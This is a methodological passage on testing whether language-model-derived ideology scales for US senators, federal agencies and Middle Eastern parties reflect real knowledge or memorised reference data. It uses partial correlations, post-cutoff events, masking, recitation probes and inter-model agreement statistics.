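ChatGPT's liberal-conservative scale correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, 0.941 with activists' perceptions and 0.933 with CFscores. Its correlation with DW-NOMINATE was lower within each party, at 0.838 in one and 0.649 in the other.

By the formula in the last section, if the average within-party correlation is 0.74, a gap between the parties of about five within-party standard deviations is enough to produce an overall correlation of 0.967. With a gap that wide, a scale that gave all Democrats one score and all Republicans another would correlate with the reference measure at about 0.93. The within-party correlations are therefore better evidence that the model had information about individual senators.

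The same pattern appears in a country with more parties. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared a language model's scores for 225 members of the Swiss parliament with scores based on their votes, and found a correlation of 0.963. But the model placed the Social Democrats further right than their votes did, and it was worse at telling them apart from one another than at telling apart members of other parties.

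Government agencies don't belong to parties, so their correlations don't have this problem. Wu and colleagues compared the agency scales with a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives judged whether agencies leaned liberal or conservative. The correlations were 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.82 for Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral Small 3. But a model could produce correlations this high either by knowing about the agencies or by remembering the survey's results. To test for copying, Wu and colleagues used the several reference measures that exist for senators.

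### Partial correlation

If ChatGPT had copied DW-NOMINATE with some random mistakes, its scale would still correlate with activists' perceptions, but only because DW-NOMINATE does. A *partial correlation* removes this indirect link. The researcher predicts both the model's scale and the activists' scores from DW-NOMINATE, takes the errors of the two predictions, and correlates them. For a scale $x$, a reference measure $y$ and a single control $z$,

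$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

For example, suppose that the model's scale correlates at 0.94 with activists' perceptions and 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE, and that the two reference measures correlate with each other at 0.90. A noisy copy of DW-NOMINATE would be expected to correlate with the activists at only 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873. The partial correlation is

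$$\frac{0.94 - 0.873}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.97^2)(1 - 0.90^2)}} = \frac{0.067}{0.106} \approx 0.63.$$

The model and the activists therefore agree about senators in ways that DW-NOMINATE does not account for. If the observed correlation had been 0.873, the partial correlation would have been zero. (For a perfect copy, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because no errors remain to correlate.)

Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scale with each reference measure while controlling for the other two. The results for all senators were:

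| Reference measure | Source | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DW-NOMINATE | Votes in Congress | 0.967 | 0.441 |
| Activists' perceptions | Pairwise survey questions | 0.941 | 0.621 |
| CFscores | Campaign donations | 0.933 | 0.300 |

All three partial correlations are well above zero, which would not happen if the scale were a noisy copy of any one measure. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that ChatGPT was not repeating a single source.

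Among Republicans, however, the partial correlation with CFscores was −0.360. If two Republicans had the same voting score and the same reputation among activists, ChatGPT tended to rate the one with the more conservative donors as *less* conservative. A partial correlation can be negative even when the ordinary correlation is positive. Suppose that, within the party, the model's scale correlates at 0.3 with donations and 0.8 with activists' perceptions, and that donations and perceptions correlate at 0.6. Then 0.3 is less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the partial correlation between the scale and donations is about −0.38. The negative value means that ChatGPT's scale agreed with donations less than its agreement with the other measures would predict. This still weakens the idea that ChatGPT drew on all three kinds of information, because there is no sign that it drew on donations among Republicans.

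The highest figure, 0.621 for activists' perceptions, also has more than one possible explanation. ChatGPT may have learned the senators' reputations from the same news that activists read. But both scales also come from pairwise questions and a Bradley-Terry fit, and they may share a bias. Hopkins and Noel found that activists tended to place unfamiliar senators nearer the centre. A model that chose by fame would do the same (see the section on hallucinated judgements). Controlling for votes and donations does not remove an effect that fame has on both activists and the model.

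### Dropping one predictor at a time

Wu and colleagues also used regressions, which predict one measure from several others. To test whether a predictor contributes anything, the researcher fits the regression with it and without it, and compares the two values of $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains. With $n$ senators and $k$ predictors in the full regression, the test statistic is

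$$F = \frac{R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{dropped}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{full}}} \times (n - k - 1).$$

A large $F$ means that dropping the predictor worsens the regression's fit by more than chance would explain. With this many senators, any value above about 4 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Activists' perceptions pass easily. Take a regression that predicts ChatGPT's scale from the three reference measures. A partial correlation of 0.621 means that dropping activists' perceptions increases the unexplained variance by

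$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.621^2} - 1 \approx 63\%.$$

$F$ would be about 60 with 100 senators, and still about 35 with 60. If we instead predict activists' perceptions from DW-NOMINATE, CFscores and ChatGPT's scale, dropping ChatGPT's scale also increases the unexplained variance by 63%.

The regression test is not separate evidence, though. If both tests use the same senators and measures, the partial correlation $r$ determines the result, because

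$$F = \frac{r^2}{1 - r^2} \times (n - k - 1).$$

The regression adds a significance level, but any flaw in the partial correlation affects it too.

A measure may contribute something even if its result is not significant. Among 50 members of one party, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.28 in size to pass the 5% threshold. If the true value were 0.2, the test would miss it nearly three times in four. A researcher who finds no significant effect should therefore report the confidence interval, which here would often stretch from slightly below zero to around 0.4.

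### Copies that would pass these tests

The reasoning behind the tests is sound if the scale is a noisy copy of one of the three reference measures and keeps the spacing between that measure's values. Several other kinds of copy would also pass the tests.

A model's scale may correlate with activists' perceptions even after controlling for current DW-NOMINATE scores because the model has copied a different edition of those scores. Researchers recalculate DW-NOMINATE as new votes come in, and Voteview's *Current Versus Past DW-NOMINATE Scores* (2015) provides a file listing the then-current scores alongside those from eight earlier releases. Suppose a model has memorised an old edition that correlates at 0.97 with the current one. If activists' perceptions correlate at 0.92 with the old edition and 0.90 with the current one, the copied scale will have a partial correlation of 0.44 with those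 perceptions, controlling for the current edition.

CFscores also come in several versions. Meisels and colleagues describe one called DW-DIME, which uses machine learning to predict legislators' NOMINATE positions from their donations. A model that had memorised DW-DIME could have positive partial correlations with both DW-NOMINATE and ordinary CFscores, so it would seem to be combining votes and donations by itself.

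A memorised source outside the three would pass for a similar reason. If four measures of ideology all correlate with one another at 0.9, the partial correlation between any two of them, controlling for the other two, is

$$\frac{0.9}{1 + 2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.32.$$

A perfect copy of the fourth measure would therefore have a partial correlation of 0.32 with each of the other three. Newer models have more sources to copy from. For example, Bonica published composite scores in 2024, which ChatGPT-3.5 could not have copied but its successors could.

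A model that had memorised DW-NOMINATE and the activists' scores and averaged them would also pass, because its scale would have a strong partial correlation with both. ChatGPT could have learned some of the activists' results. Hopkins and Noel's paper appeared in January 2022, after the model's training cutoff, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) had reported in June 2021 that activists once rated Toomey among the 25 most conservative senators. That report contains much less than a table of scores, but it shows that the paper's publication date does not rule out copying.

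A model that copies a measure can also change its spacing, because pairwise answers preserve the order of the senators better than the distances between them. Suppose that the parties are six within-party standard deviations apart on both DW-NOMINATE and the activists' scale, and that the two measures correlate at 0.7 within each party. If a model copies DW-NOMINATE but widens the gap between the parties, its scale will have a partial correlation of 0.37 with activists' perceptions, controlling for DW-NOMINATE, even though the model used only DW-NOMINATE and the party labels in the prompt. Calculating partial correlations within each party removes this effect, so those figures are more convincing than the ones for all senators. Using senators' ranks within their party would also remove most other changes of spacing.

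### Senators on whom the measures disagree

Checking individual senators' scores can reveal that a scale copies an existing measure even when the correlations don't, because a copy repeats the original's mistakes. DW-NOMINATE makes a well-known mistake because it treats legislators who vote together as similar. A left-wing Democrat who votes against a bill for doing too little therefore looks like the Republicans who oppose it for doing too much. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) note that the scores of several new House Democrats still seemed wrong after more than 540 votes. Meisels and colleagues call this the "AOC problem", after Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, because it puts well-known progressives among the party's moderates.

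Bernie Sanders also votes against his Democratic colleagues from the left, and ChatGPT places him further left than DW-NOMINATE does. This is good evidence that the model did not simply look up his DW-NOMINATE score, but weaker evidence that it weighed his record carefully. Many articles call Sanders a socialist, and a model that chose by fame would also put a famous senator on the Democratic side at the liberal end.

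Fame may also help explain why Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader at the time, ranks further to the right on ChatGPT's scale than on DW-NOMINATE. Senate procedure is another possible reason. Only a senator who was not on the losing side can ask for a vote to be held again, so leaders who are about to lose sometimes switch to the winning side. DW-NOMINATE counts these votes like any others, but they would not affect press coverage of McConnell's views.

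Joe Manchin and Susan Collins are a better test of the fame explanation. Both are well known, so a model that chose by fame would place Manchin among the most liberal Democrats and Collins among the most conservative Republicans. ChatGPT did neither. The reference measures disagree about which of the two is more liberal. DW-NOMINATE places every Democrat to the left of every Republican, but activists in 2016 placed Manchin to the right of Collins. Hopkins and Noel consider the activists' view defensible, since Manchin opposes abortion and Collins supports abortion rights.

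A researcher can extend this test by listing the senators on whom two reference measures disagree most, such as Romney, Toomey and Sasse, and checking which measure the model's scale matches more closely. Meisels and colleagues offer a way to do this for everyone at once, by splitting each measure into the part it shares with the consensus and a remainder unique to it. If a model's scale correlated with the remainder of DW-NOMINATE, including that measure's mistakes about the left of the Democratic Party, copying would be a likely explanation.

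### Asking for the scores directly

O'Hagan and Schein (2024) asked GPT to rate each senator's ideology with a number instead of comparing senators in pairs. Wu notes that these scores also correlated highly with the first dimension of NOMINATE.

Asking for a number makes copying easier, since a model that has memorised a senator's score only has to repeat it. It also makes copying easier to detect, because numbers that matched the published ones to two decimal places would leave little doubt about their source. Asking for scores on an unfamiliar scale, such as 0 to 70, can make repetition harder, though a model might still convert the numbers. Copying is harder to detect in pairwise answers because they contain no numbers to compare with the published scores. The similar results of the two methods do not rule out copying, because a model could use the same memorised table to answer both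 kinds of question.

### Scales for guns and abortion

No existing measure directly matched the scales of support for gun control and abortion rights, but interest groups rate senators on both issues. The National Rifle Association, which opposes gun control, gives politicians grades from A to F, and NARAL, a group that supports abortion rights, scored them on their votes. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* reports that the two scales predicted these ratings better than the liberal-conservative scale alone. The model's answers about guns therefore contained information that its answers about ideology did not.

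But the same result would appear if the model had memorised the ratings. Newspapers often mention a politician's NRA grade, and a model that ranked senators by grade would produce a gun control scale that differed from ideology wherever the grades do. Agreement with the grades supports the claim that the scale concerns guns, but it cannot show that the scale contains any information the grades lack. To test whether it does, a researcher could use the scale and the grades together to predict senators' votes on gun bills, then drop the scale and see whether the predictions get worse.

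The ratings are also too coarse to check most of the scale. If dozens of senators have an A, the grades can't be used to check their order, which is what a researcher would most like to learn from the new scale. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that researchers cannot assess the errors in a model's output without a validation sample, a small set of cases measured independently. For gun control, experts could read the records of perhaps 20 senators with the same grade and put them in order. The model could not have memorised this new ranking, or a vote held after its training cutoff.

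## Tests for memorised training data

Agreement with a published measure cannot show whether a model copied it, because the measure was available to copy. Researchers can learn more by limiting what the model could have known, for example by using a scale built from its judgements to predict something that happened after its training data ended.

### Events after the training cutoff

In June 2022, nine months after ChatGPT-3.5's stated training cutoff, the Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a gun control law, with the support of 15 Republicans. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* tested whether its gun control scale predicted the votes of 45 Republican senators, controlling for their DW-NOMINATE scores. The coefficient on the scale was 21.484 (standard error 8.258, p < 0.01).

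The coefficient looks very large because the scores run only from 0 to 1. If we read it as a change in log-odds, as in a logistic regression, a senator who scored 0.1 higher had about 8.6 times the odds of voting for the law. This estimate is imprecise because there are so few senators, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.7 to 43.

If the stated cutoff is right, the model can't have remembered the vote. The scale must also have contained information about guns that the senators' general ideology did not. But the test doesn't show where the model got that information. The National Rifle Association (NRA) had published its grades before the cutoff, and a model that copied them might have predicted the vote just as well. Among Republicans, the study's regression for NRA grades had an $R^2$ of only 0.214, which is evidence against close copying. The model could still have relied on another group's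 ratings or on a newspaper's list of senators open to compromise. A researcher can test each suspected source by adding it to the regression, but can't test sources they haven't thought of.

The test also depends on the cutoff date, and OpenAI is the only source for that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and that only the release date is a strict limit. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, five months after the vote, so its release date does not rule out that its training data included the vote.

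Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't help. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs from models' answers to questions about dated events. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, while the company's stated date was July 2024 and the benchmark estimated that the model's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. The cutoff can also vary between sources in the training data. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a source often stops well before the reported cutoff, partly because new collections of web pages contain many old pages. A test like the gun vote still works if the model's knowledge stops early, but not if it extends too late.

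*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows why, with small samples, similar accuracy before and after the training cutoff does not prove that a model relied on skill, though some researchers treat it as proof. Suppose a model predicts 90% of votes correctly before the cutoff and 37 out of 45 (82%) after it. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 69% to 91%, so a real loss of accuracy could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

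Like new events, people who entered the records after a model's training cutoff can be used to test for memorisation, but only for some qualities. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had models infer voters' ethnicity from their names. The models remained accurate for people who first registered to vote after the cutoff, and for invented names, so they were not just recalling voter files. The same test wouldn't work for a newly elected senator's views on gun control, because a name gives no clue to them as it does to ethnicity.

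A model may predict new data correctly just by repeating old data. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) had two models rate countries on indicators from V-Dem, a project in which experts assess democracy around the world. It compared the answers with ratings that V-Dem published after the models' training cutoffs, so the models can't have copied that release. But a country's ratings usually change little in a year, so a model that repeated the previous release would have done nearly as well. The test also works only for models trained before the ratings were published, and the newer models that *JEV versus LLMs* compared with the same ratings were trained afterwards.

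### The study of federal agencies

Wu had a firmer cutoff in the agencies study, because all three open-weight models came out before February 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration initiative, began the layoffs. Their training data therefore contained no record of the layoffs.

The 123 agencies in the study form 7,503 pairs, and Wu asked each model about every pair three times. Llama's scale put the Environmental Protection Agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission among the most liberal agencies, and the immigration enforcement agency ICE and the Joint Chiefs of Staff among the most conservative. Wu then used each scale to predict which agencies had suffered layoffs by 12 May 2025, controlling for their budgets and staff numbers:

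| Model | Correlation with 2014 survey | Coefficient for layoffs (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | −5.55 (1.23) |
| Phi-4 | 0.82 | −5.24 (1.26) |
| Mistral Small 3 | 0.80 | −4.57 (1.21) |

Agencies that the models judged more conservative were less likely to have layoffs, and all three coefficients are far larger than chance would explain. Budget and staff numbers made no significant difference.

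The models may have memorised the 2014 survey of federal executives, whose results appeared in a journal in 2018, years before any of these models. Bonica had already shown that the survey's scores predict the layoffs, so a model that had memorised the survey would have matched it closely and predicted the layoffs too. Neither result rules out memorisation. Wu acknowledges that outsiders often can't inspect the training data of even open-weight models such as Llama, and does not report asking the models to recite the survey.

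If the Phi-4 and Mistral scales were copies of the survey with unrelated errors, their published correlations with it (0.82 and 0.80) imply that they would correlate with each other at about 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.66. They correlate at 0.92, which gives a partial correlation of 0.77 with the survey controlled. The two scales therefore share something that the survey lacks, either knowledge of the agencies or a common bias. Predicting the layoffs from both the survey and a model's scale would show whether the scale adds useful information.

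Wu's second scale is better evidence against memorisation. Llama judged which of two agencies people were more likely to see as producing knowledge, spreading it, or supporting institutions such as universities and the media. The idea came from the writer Curtis Yarvin, who argues that these institutions have been captured by progressives and should be dissolved. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health ranked near the top. The scale predicted layoffs even after controlling for the 2014 ideology survey (coefficient 2.98, standard error 1.34). Nobody had measured this quality of agencies before, so Llama had no table to copy, and the control shows that the scale did not just reproduce the survey.

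However, Wu chose what to measure while the layoffs were under way, so hindsight could have shaped the question even though the training cutoff kept it out of the models' answers. Wu warns that repeatedly refining prompts could produce a measure that correlates with events but has no theoretical basis, and recommends using the method only where a strong theory or real-world evidence already suggests that the quality being measured matters. The training data could also have included politicians' earlier calls to cut particular agencies, which would help the models predict the layoffs even if the data didn't cover the layoffs themselves.

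To find out whether the models copied the survey, a researcher could repeat the study with a model whose training data predates it. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models, each trained only on text available before a certain date, and *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar series with yearly cutoffs. If a model whose training data ended before 2014 still reproduced the survey, it could not have copied it. A failure to reproduce it would be hard to interpret, because the DatedGPT models, at least, are small and might have learned too little about the agencies.

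### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is *masking*, in which the researcher removes names, dates and other identifying details, then checks whether the model's answers change. If an answer depends on a senator's memorised score, it should change when the text no longer identifies the senator.

If a question contains only two senators' names, masking them leaves nothing to judge, so the researcher first has to give the model a description of each senator, such as a list of votes. The test then shows whether the model can judge a record it reads, but not whether it did anything similar when it saw only the names.

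In *Poli-Bias* (2026), two models scored pairs of texts about countries in international conflicts, first with the real names and then with the countries, their capitals and their leaders masked by placeholders. Agreement between the masked and original scores was 0.97 for Claude and 0.95 for GLM-4.7, where 1 means identical scores. Repeating Claude's original judgements without masking gave 0.99, so hiding the names made little difference. Claude could identify both countries in only about a tenth of the masked pairs. But masking introduced a new bias in GLM-4.7, whose choice between the countries depended on their placeholder labels.

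Deleting names is not enough to hide a politician's identity in a text. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of posts on X by three Spanish party leaders, also replaced nicknames, party names, accounts, hashtags and 54 hand-picked slogans, but some clues remained. One masked post attacked an unnamed politician for boasting about economic growth, which suggests that its writer was in opposition.

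Researchers can test their masking by asking a model to identify the hidden details. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) prompts a model to name the company, its industry and the date from each masked text. If the model correctly identifies the company or the date, the text is processed further.

Financial researchers have used this test the most, and their results differ widely. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu gave GPT-4o masked transcripts of companies' calls with investors. It recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the correct quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's. It even identified a call by Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, from a passage about production delays and retail orders. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), by contrast, ten models tried to identify stocks from the masked information that a trading program would see. The best model included the right stock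 in its five guesses only 10.2% of the time, not far above chance. A list of a senator's votes is probably more like the transcripts, since a few unusual votes would identify Collins or Manchin.

If the model identifies a senator in this test, the masking has failed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that even if it doesn't, a clue that the test did not cover, such as the senator's region or the period, may still lead it to use what it has memorised.

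A change in accuracy after masking is also hard to interpret. Accuracy may fall because the model can no longer use memorised data or because masking removed information the task required. It may also rise. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) replaced company names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah" and got better forecasts than with the original headlines. This suggests that the model's general associations with the companies hurt its forecasts more than memorised data helped them.

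Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether economic growth had been above 2.5% in a given quarter, and told it to use nothing from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that limit and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

Swapping names may reveal more about a political scale than hiding them. A researcher could describe two senators' records and swap the names, so that Cruz's record appears under Collins's name. The researcher could then check whether the model's judgement follows the record, which would mean it is using the text, or the name, which would mean it is relying on what it learned about that senator in training. What it learned could be general knowledge rather than a memorised score.

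### Asking the model to recite the source

A more direct test is to ask the model to reproduce a table it may have memorised. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) describes several ways to do this. The researcher can give the model the first rows of a file and ask for the next ones, start from a random place in the file instead, or remove one distinctive value from a row and ask the model to fill it in. In an earlier paper with the same main title, GPT-3.5 correctly completed 35 of 136 rows of Iris, a famous table of flower measurements, and GPT-4 completed 125.

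The same method would work for DW-NOMINATE or the 2014 survey of agencies. But even a model that recited every score correctly might not have used them in its pairwise judgements. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested how well 37 models could stand in for people answering a questionnaire, and how much of the questionnaire they could recall. The correlation between the two was −0.04. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. It also correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time, which they attribute to it having seen the bills in training. But only 7.4% of the bills passed, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 92.6% of the time. The predictions are therefore not evidence that GPT-4o remembered what happened to the bills, though the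 exact completions are good evidence that it had memorised some of the descriptions.

Failure to recite a table is even weaker evidence, because a table can affect a model's answers without being recoverable. *Elephants Never Forget* accepts that a model may have memorised a table that no prompt can extract, and Ludwig and colleagues note that exposure to a text can help a model that has not memorised it. Pairwise questions also require less than recitation, since a model could forget every NOMINATE score and still remember from the table that one senator is to the left of another. Similarly, Attia and Chudziak found that models could often put parties in order without being able to give their levels. A model may also have learned the order from newspaper articles based on the scores, without seeing the table.

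Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a way to test whether recall affects a model's answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in Wu's study, only a company's name and a date, and asked whether its share price had gone up or down. The model could also reply "unknown". They measured recall by the probability that it would commit itself:

$$L = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}.$$

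The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for the day in 2020 when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan. The average $L$ was well above zero in the years before the model's cutoff and dropped almost to zero immediately afterwards.

They then asked the model to make forecasts from news headlines, and fitted a regression that predicts the actual return $Y$ from the forecast $F$:

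$$Y = a + bF + cL + d(F \times L) + \text{error}.$$

If $d$ is positive, the forecasts are more informative where the model recalls more, which suggests that memory is contributing to them. A one-step rise in the forecast, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher on average. A one-standard-deviation increase in $L$ raised this difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. The additional effect disappeared for dates after the cutoff.

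To adapt this test to the agency study, someone could ask Llama for each agency's score in the 2014 survey, with "unknown" as an option, and then check whether its scale matches the survey better for the agencies where it gives a score. A positive result would be ambiguous, because the model probably recalls more about well-known agencies and would probably also judge them better without copying. Gao and colleagues could check their result on dates after the cutoff, but the survey has no later edition that would allow a similar check.

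### Tracing answers to the training data

Researchers use all these tests to infer what was in the training data, but for a few models they can look at the data directly. The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, have published their training text as well as the models. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used this text to study how two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, judge which of two things is more popular.

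They built a searchable index of the whole collection, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They sampled people, places, organisations, works of art and products, and counted how often each item's name and alternative names appeared in the collection. This count is the item's *exposure*. For each of the five types, they kept the 200 items with the lowest exposure and the 200 with the highest, for a total of 2,000.

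The models judged popularity in two ways. They rated each item from 0 to 1,000 three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They also compared items of the same type in pairs, three times per pair. The researchers took the majority answer and fitted a Bradley-Terry scale. For comparison, they collected the number of views of each item's Wikipedia page up to the end of 2024, when the training data stopped. The table shows the average rank correlation of each measure with exposure:

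| Measure | All items | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| OLMo 7B, ratings | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| OLMo 7B, pairwise scale | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| OLMo 32B, ratings | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| OLMo 32B, pairwise scale | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations for all items are inflated because the researchers left out everything between the rare and common extremes. A model that could tell rare items from common ones, but ranked them at random within each group, would still get a correlation of 0.75. The correlations within each group are better evidence, and they are moderate for the common items and weak for the rare ones.

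The pairwise scale tracked exposure more closely than the ratings did in every column. Mozafari and colleagues attribute this to the reliability of the pairwise judgements, but much of the advantage may come from the number of answers behind each score. Each rating score averages three answers, while each item's pairwise score draws on comparisons with 399 others, so random errors are far more likely to cancel out. The prompts also differed, since the models gave a short justification for each comparison but only a number for each rating. The larger model's ratings came much closer to its pairwise scale, which suggests that the smaller model's ratings were noisier rather than based on different information.

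They conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. But the table only gives correlations with exposure, so it doesn't show how closely the judgements followed page views. Nor does a correlation prove that exposure caused the judgements, since famous people appear more often in the training data and a model can also learn from the text that they are famous. To separate the effects of exposure and fame, somebody would have to train a model on data in which some names appeared more or less often than their fame would suggest.

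How often a name appears in the training data is a natural measure of popularity, but not of whether a senator is liberal. For a political scale, a researcher could instead search the training data for the suspected source. If the data contained no rows of the NOMINATE file and no articles that quoted its scores, OLMo's agreement with NOMINATE could not have come from copying them. Finding the file would show only that copying was possible. To test whether the file affected the scale, the researcher would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results.

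Indexing the collection took 16 powerful computers seven days, and the project used about 100 terabytes of storage. Most political scientists therefore could not repeat the work from scratch. The result would also apply only to OLMo, because the companies behind most other models keep their training data secret.

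## Agreement between models and with people

Few researchers can search a model's training data, but anyone can put the same questions to a second model or to people. A second model is most useful for finding mistakes that only the first one makes. For example, Llama may confuse a senator with a more liberal namesake. If a model from another company doesn't, the senator will have different positions on the scales built from the two models' judgements.

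Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because they have learned from much of the same text. If the articles in both sets of training data exaggerate how conservative a senator is, both models probably will too. Two of the models in the agencies study produced very similar scales, but this may only mean that they had learned the same reputations for the agencies.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

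*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

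A pairwise question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Researchers instead record each model's verdicts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and correlate these records between models. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $r$, their votes contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

independent votes. As more models join, this number approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it.

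*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models of the same kind could not have raised this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. People disagreed on many of the questions, so unanimous answers to easier questions should be more reliable. But the number of independent votes was also low, at 2.0, on a set of pairwise comparisons.

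Newer models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two texts. Each model was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were worth 1.4 independent votes. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong answer there.

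Small open models made different mistakes from leading models, and the two groups' errors correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the small models made many more errors.

Choosing models from different families does not reliably solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found that the errors of such models were still not independent when they all had the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with JEV and a similar judging system from another company. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, and the language models also made nearly all of JEV's confident errors.

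Shared errors also make a scale's standard errors too small if a researcher pools several models' answers and treats each as a separate observation. The same happens when one model repeats an answer and each repeat is counted separately. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one set of texts was better than another, using repeated samples of 100 pairs. In one category, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

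### Krippendorff's alpha

Studies with several judges often report *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the judges' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same item. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is 1 if the judges always agree, about 0 if their scores for the same item are no closer than scores picked at random, and negative if they are further apart than that.

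Suppose two models score three parties from −10 to 10, and the second model always gives a score two points higher:

| | Party P | Party Q | Party R | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties far apart | −8 and −6 | 0 and 2 | 6 and 8 | 0.95 |
| Parties close together | 0 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 0.55 |

The models differ by two points every time, so $D_o$ is 4 in both rows. But $D_e$ falls from 81.3 in the first row to 8.8 in the second, because the scores in the second row are less spread out. A high alpha can therefore come from scoring a set of very different parties, just as a wide gap between Democrats and Republicans inflates a correlation.

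Unlike a correlation, alpha is also lower when one judge gives consistently higher scores than the other. The two models in the table rank the parties identically, so their scores correlate perfectly and would imply the same pairwise judgements.

For pairwise answers, $D_o$ is the share of pairs on which two models pick different winners. If the order of the names is random, $D_e$ is about 50%, so models that agree on 90% of pairs have an alpha of about 0.8. Other versions of alpha use only the order of the scores. Every version works when some scores are missing.

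### Nine models on Middle Eastern parties

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, used alpha in a study of political parties in the Middle East and North Africa, many of which the standard expert surveys and manifesto datasets do not cover. The panel had nine models from eight laboratories: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Grok from the United States, and DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen from China. Working separately, the models scored 80 parties from −10 to 10 on up to 16 subjects, such as economic policy, religion and relations with Iran. If a subject did not apply to a party, the score was left blank, because a zero would have recorded the party as centrist.

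Alpha was 0.86 when calculated from the scores and 0.87 from their order. It had also been 0.86 when the panel had only five models. Agreement varied by subject. Pairs of models differed by an average of 1.3 points on Palestinian rights, 3.2 on pan-Arabism and 4.0 on sectarian power-sharing (for which there were only 11 parties). The models agreed least on some of the regional questions that existing datasets cover worst.

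A high overall alpha can also hide serious mistakes. In the first version of the study, an import error attached 154 of GPT's 961 ratings to the wrong parties. Most went to entries that did not exist, but 42 went to real parties. Correcting them raised the order-based alpha only from 0.86 to 0.87.

Gara also tested whether written definitions helped. Gemini and Grok scored parties twice, first given only the meanings of the two ends of each scale, and later given full definitions. Their scores moved by 1.8 points on average, and 19% moved by three or more. One model placed the Israeli party Likud at +4 for commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because the party takes part in elections, but at −3 once the definition included how a party uses power. The average gap between the two models fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points, and their correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. In a larger test with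 eight models, the average gap fell from 2.43 to 2.12.

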